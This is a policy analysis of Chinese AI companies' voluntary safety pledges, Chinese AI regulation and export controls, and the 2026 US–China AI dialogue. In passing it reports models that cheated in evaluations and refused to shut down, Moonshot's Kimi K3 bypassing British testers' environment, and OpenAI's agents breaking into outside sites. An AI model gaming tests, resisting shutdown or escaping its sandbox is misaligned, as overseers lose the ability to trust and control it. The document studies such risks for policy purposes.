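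The weak biological safeguards bear most directly on the promise that CAICT added in July 2025 to guard against misuse in high-risk scenarios. Though the text does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the framework's launch that people could misuse advanced AI for them, according to Concordia AI. A company that signed the December 2024 text could still reply that it never promised to prevent such misuse. The jailbreak results bear on commitment II, which every signatory accepted. They show that companies' red-teaming either missed well-known attacks or did not lead to adequate fixes.

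The platform also tests honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80 on this test, and 30% scored below 50. These scores would have been useful for the research on "uncontrollable elements" that CAICT dropped from the pledge in 2025.

Later editions point to the same gap. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Changes in the new version's scoring could account for part of the rise. The headline finding does not name the developers, so it cannot be held against any particular signatory. The signatories had promised only to set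 their own "realistic" baselines, and CAICT's report gives no figure for any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model that crossed Concordia AI's threshold had also crossed its developer's.

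## What pushes a Chinese firm to keep a voluntary promise?

The strongest pressure on the signatories comes from the Chinese state and mainly concerns what their models may say. The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market over its political answers, but the published tests do not check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2025, rules on AI agents and a draft export ban have come closer to addressing such risks. Foreign law and foreign customers have added little pressure so far, and commercial incentives favour fast, open release.

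### The ministry behind the domestic pledge

Singer argues that MIIT's backing gives the AIIA commitments particular weight, because Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones do and industry initiatives usually follow official priorities. A signatory that ignored CAICT's request for details of its safety work would be snubbing an arm of MIIT, which regulates telecoms. That would be riskiest for China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei and ZTE. A language-model start-up such as DeepSeek depends less on the ministry.

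Chinese companies sometimes refuse government demands. Alibaba and Tencent would not hand over data on their customers' loans, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Loan data is a valuable asset, which suggests that companies resist when compliance would hurt their business. Publishing a short description of safety work takes almost no effort, yet four of the 22 AIIA signatories published none in July 2025, with no known consequence.

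The backing also helps only where the ministry's think tank, CAICT, wants companies to act. In the preface to its January 2026 report, CAICT describes safety as a core to embed in the "flywheel" of development. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT accepts that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. A company that follows CAICT's priorities therefore has little reason to make loss of control a high priority.

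### Did an earlier pledge lead to law?

Singer cites the pledge of 2019–2020 as evidence that the alliance's work can become regulation. On 31 May 2019, two years after it was founded, AIIA released a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline and invited comments until 30 June, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). New America found the contents relatively general. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the pledge opens with the aims of clarifying basic principles for developing and using AI and building a "fair and orderly" environment. Over the same two years, the alliance's working groups wrote the recommendations that Singer links to later rules.

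China then adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media such as deepfakes, in 2022. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the deep synthesis rules required providers to watermark generated content and keep it from violating people's rights over their likeness or harming the "nation's image". The two regulations also created the algorithm registry, a filing system that later rules on generative AI built on.

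The order of the dates doesn't show that the pledge caused the rules, and Singer does not quite claim that it did. He calls the recommendations, rather than the pledge, the foundation of the regulations, and he doesn't match any recommendation to a clause. Sheehan traces the rules to several other sources, including face-swap apps, investigative journalism and ideas put forward by companies. AIIA may have been a channel for those ideas. But CAC led the drafting, not MIIT, and a Carnegie Endowment (2023) study found that information control was a central goal of all the main rules, whereas the 2019 pledge was about ethics and orderly development.

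The working groups' recommendations probably had some influence on later regulation, but nobody has shown how much. Proving it would take a passage from the recommendations that reappears in a regulation, or a drafter's account of using one. Believing that voluntary measures tend to become law may have been enough to make a company take the AIIA commitments seriously in 2024. But the precedent gives companies no particular reason to expect rules on severe risks, since what became law after 2019 was mostly what CAC already cared about.

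### The filing regime

China's 2023 measures on generative AI give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) power over launches. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file it with the regulator. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the local office. By 31 October 2026 the national regulator had accepted 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 apps, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published that November. The national regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. These figures count neither models nor companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

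The assessment consists largely of asking the model questions. Companies draw these from a bank built around a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. The document mainly addresses content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations, according to Concordia AI. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, at least 96% of a company's training material must count as safe, and a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the prompts likely to draw an unwanted answer, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 24.KG, a Kyrgyz news site. Unsafe material includes subversion of state power, violence and discrimination. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft the rules.

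These figures are risk thresholds that a model must meet before launch, and the AIIA commitments have none for severe risks. They make it less likely that Chinese companies or officials object to numerical limits as such. Alibaba and DeepSeek worked on limits for political and social content within a year of signing a pledge that contains no limit for weapons or cyberattacks.

TC260's 2024 document covered frontier risks only by reminding providers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, noted that the document set no concrete tests for these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard based on it left these risks out. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has taken part in Chinese debates on AI legislation, later said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that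 China's rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This part of Chinese law therefore does not directly support the red-teaming for severe threats that the Seoul signatories promise.

The filing duty also applies to services rather than models, so it does not clearly cover weights that a company posts for download abroad or a model that it uses only in-house.

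Ng suggested that regulators could extend the regime without new legislation by adding questions about biological weapons to the self-assessments companies already complete before they file. Whether CAC has done so is unconfirmed. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), one obstacle is that institutions able to test frontier models often lack authority, while those with authority have often not used it. In China, CAICT has the benchmarks, but CAC has the power to stop a launch.

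### New duties in 2025 and 2026

China has added rules piecemeal since then. Zhang Linghan defends this in China Daily as a "small, fast and targeted" approach that leaves room for innovation. Geopolitechs interprets it as caution, saying that CAC has been slow to issue more binding rules and has worked through TC260's frameworks instead.

Several of the new rules require things that companies had already promised to do. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata since 1 September 2025, and reporting rules issued that month require most network operators to notify the provincial regulator of a larger cybersecurity incident within four hours. The labelling rules overlap with the Seoul practice on recognising AI content, and the reporting rules overlap with the emergency procedures in AIIA commitment IV. Measures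 requiring clear disclosure for human-like chatbots followed in 2026, and Sina's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) presents them as a response to emotional dependence on AI companions. None of these rules has much to do with catastrophic risk, and neither does the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which created no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

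Enforcement has followed the same priorities. Mondaq found that local penalties centred on content and missing filings. In Shanghai, platforms directed by the regulator had removed more than 820,000 pieces of unlawful material and over 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. Chinese companies have good reason to expect CAC to act on breaches of its content rules.

MIIT has been more active on research ethics. In August 2025, it and other departments proposed ethics reviews for AI research, with a second review by outside experts for projects on highly autonomous decision-making systems. The government has since issued the measures in interim form. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a system that treats ethics partly as a service companies can buy, and so combines risk control with support for industry. Reviewing autonomous systems is relevant to loss of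 control, but an ethics committee's approval is not equivalent to a published threshold.

Chinese regulators' clearest move towards addressing frontier risk concerns AI agents. In May 2026 CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents and required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first in the world. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, covers both. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

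Two weeks later TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, compiled under CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). It discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026). The framework is not binding by itself, but OhmyNews describes it feeding into national standards, then industry rules, then company practice. Signatories help write these texts, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the second version. Companies that expect to help draft the next standard have a reason to stay on good terms with the drafters, and they probably value that more than a reputation for keeping the pledge.

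On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Alex Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a frontier model, meaning one that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) or ranks in the global top ten. An interim duty to register exports took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

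The planned export controls are the closest thing in Chinese policy to Seoul's stopping rule, since a dangerous capability would bar a transfer outright. The commerce ministry cited misuse against critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk sees the licensing of frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. Either way, the controls cover exports, so a developer could release a model in China that it may not export.

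### Europe, investors and foreign customers

The EU's AI Act is the foreign law closest to the Seoul promises. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should adopt a safety framework, set risk tiers and assess severe risks such as loss of control and help with weapons. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. It is unconfirmed whether any has signed since.

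Chinese companies may fall under the EU AI Act's stricter duties without signing a voluntary code. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and ChinaTalk cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese models at roughly twice that. Publishing such a model's weights does not exempt it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it has little from which to collect a fine if a developer has no office and few paying customers in Europe and its weights arrive there through download sites.

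Investors apply weaker pressure. Zhipu's Hong Kong listing requires it to disclose material risks to shareholders, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability. A false safety claim is therefore riskier for Zhipu than for an unlisted start-up, but the listing doesn't require Zhipu to make any claim about thresholds, and lawyers might advise against precise ones. Three months after listing, Zhipu still reported no official safety framework.

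Foreign customers matter more to Chinese developers each year. The Straits Times notes that Zhipu now sells through Amazon's cloud service, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world. A bank or software company has obvious reasons to ask about insecure code and leaked data, but much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, because that harm would fall on others.

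Some buyers want fewer safeguards. According to The Standard, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This was a legitimate, defensive use, and it was also good publicity for a model with looser restrictions.

### What pulls the other way

Releasing weights early is close to the core of the Chinese business model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* gives two reasons why this appeals to start-ups. DeepSeek's success showed that open release attracts attention, investment and talent. Publishing the weights also lets others supply the computing power, which helps a company short of chips that struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. A rule that kept a dangerous model unpublished would take away such a company's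 main route to customers and investors.

Chip shortages probably also limit safety work, though the evidence is indirect. The Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortages, but have had to spend engineering time reworking models for domestic chips. Thorough testing for severe risks needs engineers and computing power too, and firms face no deadline or customer demand for it.

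Competition also pushes companies to release models quickly, and the draft export rules may have added to the pressure. ChinaTalk points out that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so companies have an incentive to release models that would exceed its limits before the rules become final. By October 2026, four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had already exceeded two trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. The ministries have offered streamlined procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, which would reduce the rush if companies trusted them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may eventually regulate open-weight models by level of risk.

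The pledges include no penalty to counter these incentives. Neither the British government nor CAICT has publicly removed a company from its list, even though AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

Some companies are becoming more careful all the same. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model. The domestic pledge covers ByteDance at least partly, but Moonshot had signed neither pledge when CAICT last published a count. Moonshot made the change after British testers reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed their test environment, and in the same month as the draft ban on exporting AI with strong attack capabilities. As in 2019, the order of events does not prove the cause, but a pledge Moonshot had not signed cannot explain the change.

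### Does the ministry's backing make the promise stronger?

Singer's argument implies that a pledge backed by a Chinese ministry should bind Chinese companies more than one announced by the British and South Korean governments. The record gives this some support, since 18 of the 22 AIIA signatories answered CAICT's request within months, while Zhipu went two years without publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul. But CAICT asked only for a short account of existing practice, so companies may have followed through on the domestic pledge more often simply because it required less.

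Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more critical of the purpose of official backing. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that China's recent AI measures give the public little protection and serve largely to inform and coordinate the industry to help it grow. She is writing about legislation, but the AIIA preamble, which uses the phrase "high-quality development", fits her description. The Jamestown Foundation, in *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, likewise describes a state-centred model of governance in which information controls spread along with the technology. The 2026 framework pays more attention to loss of control than earlier ones, but it still counts ideological threats and foreign export controls among AI's safety risks, according to OhmyNews.

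For frontier risks, Zhang's account fits the evidence better than Singer's. MIIT's support probably makes companies more willing to do what CAICT asks, but CAICT has asked for little on severe risks, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge's only line on uncontrollable agents. Since then, the pressure on companies to control their agents has come from regulators. If the mandatory agent standard takes effect, DeepSeek and Alibaba will have to control their agents whether or not they signed a pledge.

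## What does signing up firms achieve when the Chinese state stays outside?

Signing up Chinese companies has produced some shared vocabulary and led one of them, Zhipu, to answer foreign researchers' questions. Most of the larger gains that supporters hoped for have either come about in other ways or not happened. Foreign institutes test Chinese models whether or not the developer signed the Seoul pledge. The US–China dialogue on AI began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations between the two governments. Company promises may still provide material for those talks, because the US government expects to discuss how developers test models before release.

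### China's place at the summits

The Chinese government was more involved in international AI diplomacy than its absence from the Seoul pledge suggests. The table compares its record with that of Chinese companies.

| Date | Occasion | Chinese government | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Signed the declaration | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Attended the ministers' session but did not join their statement | Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments |
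| November 2024 | Launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Not a member | No role |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Signed the summit statement; CnAISDA made its debut | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | Agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel | No announced role |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Called for coordination on AI safety risks | No announced role |

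China signed the broad declarations but stayed out of two arrangements that involve more technical work. One is the Seoul ministers' statement, in which governments agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. The other is the network of safety institutes, which began with nine countries and the EU and whose members compare testing methods. It is unclear why Beijing did not sign the ministers' statement.

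In Paris, by contrast, China signed the summit statement while the United States and Britain refused. The statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI and had little to do with severe risks, so signing it gave Beijing few obligations on those risks. More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

No government signed the Seoul commitments, so in a narrow sense China was no further outside the company pledge than Britain. But OpenAI and Google could work with institutes that belonged to the network and whose governments had joined the ministers' statement. Zhipu had no such institute at home in May 2024, and the Chinese government had not accepted the aim of shared thresholds.

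CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, filled part of this gap nine months later. Its loose structure does not bar it from the network, since Singer and colleagues point out that Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Unlike many newer institutes, it concentrates on catastrophic risks, the original purpose of the British and American ones. CnAISDA does not test models itself. Three of its members do (CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI), but Singer and colleagues found the quality of their evaluations sometimes unclear. There is no sign that CnAISDA had joined the network by late 2026.

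### Singer's case for scaffolding

Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and American companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built a permanent structure. At that point the two governments had agreed on little about frontier AI. The main exception was an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The argument is strongest on practical grounds. Companies run the tests, hold the results and decide when to release a model, so any agreement between governments would depend on their cooperation. Companies can make promises without a treaty and revise them as the evidence changes. If enough of them make similar promises, later negotiators start from an existing minimum standard. Singer does not present these promises as a replacement for regulation.

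If he is right that China tends to launch a domestic project before joining an international one, a pledge by Chinese companies could also be a step toward their government making an international commitment itself.

Singer said success would mean more Chinese companies signing the Seoul commitments at Paris and publishing safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. Two more companies signed, but AI Frontiers found eight months later that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The companies therefore met only a small part of Singer's conditions.

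### What a firm cannot promise

Sceptics argue that a company cannot give foreigners access, inspection or restraint if its government may forbid it. This objection is much stronger for some of the three than for others, so they need to be considered separately.

Under the draft export rules of October 2026, a Chinese company would need a licence to send a frontier model's weights abroad for pre-release testing by a foreign institute. It is unclear whether the rules would also cover foreign testers who only query a model hosted in China. If they did, a foreign institute's access would depend on a Chinese ministry, even if the company had promised it.

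An inspector might want to see training records, count chips in a data centre or question staff. No company can guarantee foreign officials this access against its own government's wishes. An American company would have the same difficulty with a Chinese inspector.

A company can hold back a dangerous model, and China's filing rules do not require a developer to launch a service. Zhipu could therefore keep the stopping rule in commitment IV of the Seoul pledge without anyone's permission, but it could not promise that the state would leave the unreleased model alone or that a rival would be as cautious.

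Supporters of the pledge can reply that the Seoul text does not require companies to do anything beyond their power, such as admitting foreign inspectors. This protects the signatories from making empty promises, but the reply also concedes much of the sceptics' point, because access and inspection across borders need the consent of both states.

### Beijing's preference for the United Nations

In China's official position, governments make the decisions and companies help carry them out through self-discipline, the method named in the domestic pledge. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing launched in October 2023, favours working towards an international AI governance body within the United Nations, which Singer and colleagues describe as China's traditionally preferred venue.

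The best argument for making rules at the UN is that more governments would have a say. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments and two governments announced them, but many countries that use AI models, including Chinese models that anyone can download, had no part in them. A rule agreed at the UN would be harder to dismiss as the standard of a few rich countries.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a version of this argument during preparations for the US–China dialogue. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says that China should take a full part in the discussion and that more countries should be heard, since the whole of society will bear the consequences of unsafe models and deepfakes.

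The UN route is slow and has no laboratory of its own. A body that depends on agreement among nearly 200 states is poorly suited to setting thresholds for models that developers replace every few months. China has not relied only on the UN. CnAISDA was created to deal with foreign safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues saw its creation as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN. China's 2026 dialogue with Washington is between the two governments alone.

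### Zhipu after Seoul

Zhipu is the best test of whether signing earns a Chinese company any trust, and the early evidence is discouraging. In January 2025, almost eight months after Seoul, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods or technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The department said Zhipu's AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

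The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from a company's models, while the Entity List concerns who benefits from American technology, so Zhipu's listing does not mean that American officials judged its safety promises worthless. A company could test thoroughly whether its models can help someone make biological weapons and still do work that serves an army. A pledge about model safety therefore does not protect signatories from the suspicion that matters most in Washington, that they help the Chinese military.

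Singer's article appeared less than two weeks after the listing and does not discuss it. The omission matters because Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul. Other Chinese companies considering signing could see that it had not protected the first Chinese signatory from American trade restrictions.

On 7 February 2025, about three weeks after the United States blacklisted Zhipu, the UK government updated the list of Seoul signatories, keeping Zhipu and adding MiniMax and 01.AI. The US blacklisting therefore did not stop Britain from including Chinese firms in the pledge.

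Zhipu also kept answering foreign researchers' surveys after the United States added it to the Entity List, and it sells through Amazon's cloud service. The list restricts what Zhipu can buy from the United States but does not stop Americans from using its models.

CAISI, part of the US department that blacklisted Zhipu, assessed the company's GLM-5.2 model in the summer of 2026. Anyone could download the model's weights by then, so the assessment is not evidence that Zhipu cooperated or that the US government trusted it more.

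American officials have continued to treat Chinese models as a single threat. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. His reported remarks did not exempt companies that had signed a safety pledge. Signing may have helped Zhipu to keep talking to researchers and the British government, but a company already open to such contact would have been more likely to sign.

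### Common words, few documents

The most visible gain from company promises is shared wording. The domestic pledge repeats much of the Seoul list of good practices, and Chinese and American developers now describe their work in terms of red-teaming, transparency and risk management. Some of this would have happened without Zhipu's signature, since CAICT also knew about the promises American companies had made to the White House. Singer notes that leading Chinese and Western scientists had also signed joint statements calling for guardrails.

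Common terms help less when each company decides what they mean, as the Seoul signatories do with their thresholds. Governments had to return to this problem in 2026. The first item Yuyuan Tantian suggested for the November dialogue was a shared classification of AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It argued that the two sides could not coordinate without agreeing on these definitions.

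Only governments can settle a definition that officials on both sides will act on, and doing so may take a long time. Even the name of the technology is in dispute. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, and said the two leaders had agreed to adopt the term. The Chinese foreign ministry, however, announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported.

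Published frameworks are a smaller gain so far, since Zhipu still had no official one in spring 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote theirs without having signed in Seoul. The Seoul text may have influenced them, but they did not need a Chinese company to sign it before they could write their framework.

The later framework for open-weight models is more likely to be a result of signing firms up, because Zhipu, a signatory, helped to write it. A company that has promised thresholds has a reason to help work out where they should lie. But Concordia AI had already co-written one framework without a signatory, and could have written the second with another developer. Zhipu may have been the natural partner because it had signed, but no account of the project confirms this.

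Voluntary commitments also leave out companies that don't sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all make strong models and never accepted the Seoul commitments. A law could require all of them to publish a safety framework. Gilad Abiri proposes a closely related topic for the next talks between the Chinese and US governments in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin. He argues that they should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Risk assessment before deployment was already the first of the Seoul commitments.

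### Foreign tests without permission

Foreign institutes have tested several Chinese models, and whether the developer had signed a pledge seems to have made little difference. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, which signed only the domestic pledge, and from Zhipu, which signed both. British testers examined Kimi K3 from Moonshot, which had signed neither. All three companies have open-weight models, which testers can download, run on their own computers and probe for weak safeguards without asking the developer.

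Moonshot is a useful comparison because it curbed its model's offensive cyber abilities after the British testers' report. The draft export rules may have contributed too, but the change suggests that a good test report can influence a company more than signing a pledge can.

These tests are seriously limited because they come after release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Zhipu released the weights, too late for the company to recall them if the testers had found a severe danger. Tests before release would be much more useful, but they require the company's consent.

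A signed promise could help a Chinese company justify at home giving a foreign institute a frontier model to test before release, since the company could present the tests as part of an existing public commitment. There is no evidence that a Chinese signatory has done this, and the Seoul text does not require it.

If the Chinese government took part, it could confirm that sharing a model with named foreign testers is legal, which a company cannot do. It could also have Chinese and foreign institutes run the same tests, so that their results could be compared. Singer and colleagues report that some of CnAISDA's members already check whether models give advice on dangerous chemicals, much as foreign institutes do. Joint work on such tests would be easier to start than joint inspection, because the testers could use open-weight models and would not need anyone's trade secrets.

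Bessent seems to have had something less ambitious in mind. In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange would only describe methods, without letting either side examine the other's models or check that companies used those methods.

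### Who would report an incident

Company promises have done least to improve the sharing of information about incidents. The Seoul signatories promised to work towards sharing information, but the pledge names no foreign recipient, sets no deadline and does not define an incident. Zhipu's stated policy is to notify its regulator, but not the public, of an unacceptable risk, so a foreign government would learn of it only if the Chinese regulator shared the information.

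The channel announced in September 2026 is meant to provide that link. However, *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, argues that frontier AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel needs. No US federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress.

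The article finds the same gap in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised to identify and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for doing so. Trump's separate Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for reporting data leaks, hacking and other AI incidents to the government. The force is not a regulator and would need others to enforce its recommendations.

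China may have the advantage when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, because the country's four-hour reporting rule for larger cybersecurity incidents could apply. The rule probably would not apply if a laboratory discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, since nothing would have been attacked, and Beijing might not find out.

If AI agents caused an incident between the two countries, their developer also could not vouch for its government's intentions. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The developer could publish its logs and explain that its agents had gone astray, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the other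 government would have reason to doubt a private company's account.

The channel remains poorly defined. Stephen Wu of the investment fund Carthage Capital asked whether the two governments had defined an "incident" at all, and who would staff the channel on each side. A stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI and a market crash would concern different ministries. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. Nothing in the Seoul commitments would resolve these questions.

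### How the official dialogue began

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round also dealt with tariff cuts and plans for joint councils on trade and investment. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the AI session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. The ministry's short account doesn't mention any company or safety institute.

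Trump and Xi then endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would be held again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue was for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI.

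Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a regional economic summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted.

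Bessent claimed a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention the military. If the agreement holds, it extends the earlier understanding on nuclear weapons with a promise that no company could have made.

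It is unconfirmed whether the second round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had agreed to hold it on 27 November and were preparing the agenda and list of participants through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, the caption to Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as due that month. The September session and the leaders' meeting are the only exchanges known to have happened.

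Rivalry continued alongside these contacts. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty like those for arms control was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

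### Did company promises lead to official contact?

There is little evidence that company promises led to the US–China dialogue, and the known pressures came from elsewhere. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, which gave a concrete example of the danger of uncontrolled agents. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in America's lead also gave him room to approve talks.

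Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary reposted from WeChat by a Chinese business site, offers a third explanation. It recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analysis produced with AI wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst rejected the finding. CNN published the story on 18 September, and the trade talks opened two days later.

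Huxiu infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one. The timing is weak evidence, since the governments had probably arranged the trade talks well before the story appeared. The episode does explain why officials on both sides might want a direct line. A military command had used AI badly, and company pledges on model safety do not cover a government's decision to trust a chatbot's report.

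Company promises are more closely connected with CnAISDA, but the influence runs mostly the other way. Singer and colleagues trace the association to Chinese scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s. Chinese experts then gained standing at home by attending Bletchley and signing an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After Britain and America created safety institutes, a group of these experts built a Chinese counterpart. In this account, inviting officials and scientists achieved what Singer had hoped company promises might.

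CnAISDA's members took up the domestic pledge only with the 2025 framework, and CAICT, a state think tank, linked the association to the pledge. The pledge gave CnAISDA something to present abroad on behalf of Chinese industry, but it did not create the association. The Seoul signatures of three start-ups have an even weaker connection to CnAISDA.

Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. If they are right, invitations to international meetings strengthen the position of concerned Chinese experts at home, largely regardless of whether companies keep their promises. Inviting Zhipu alone does less for those experts than inviting CnAISDA or a ministry.

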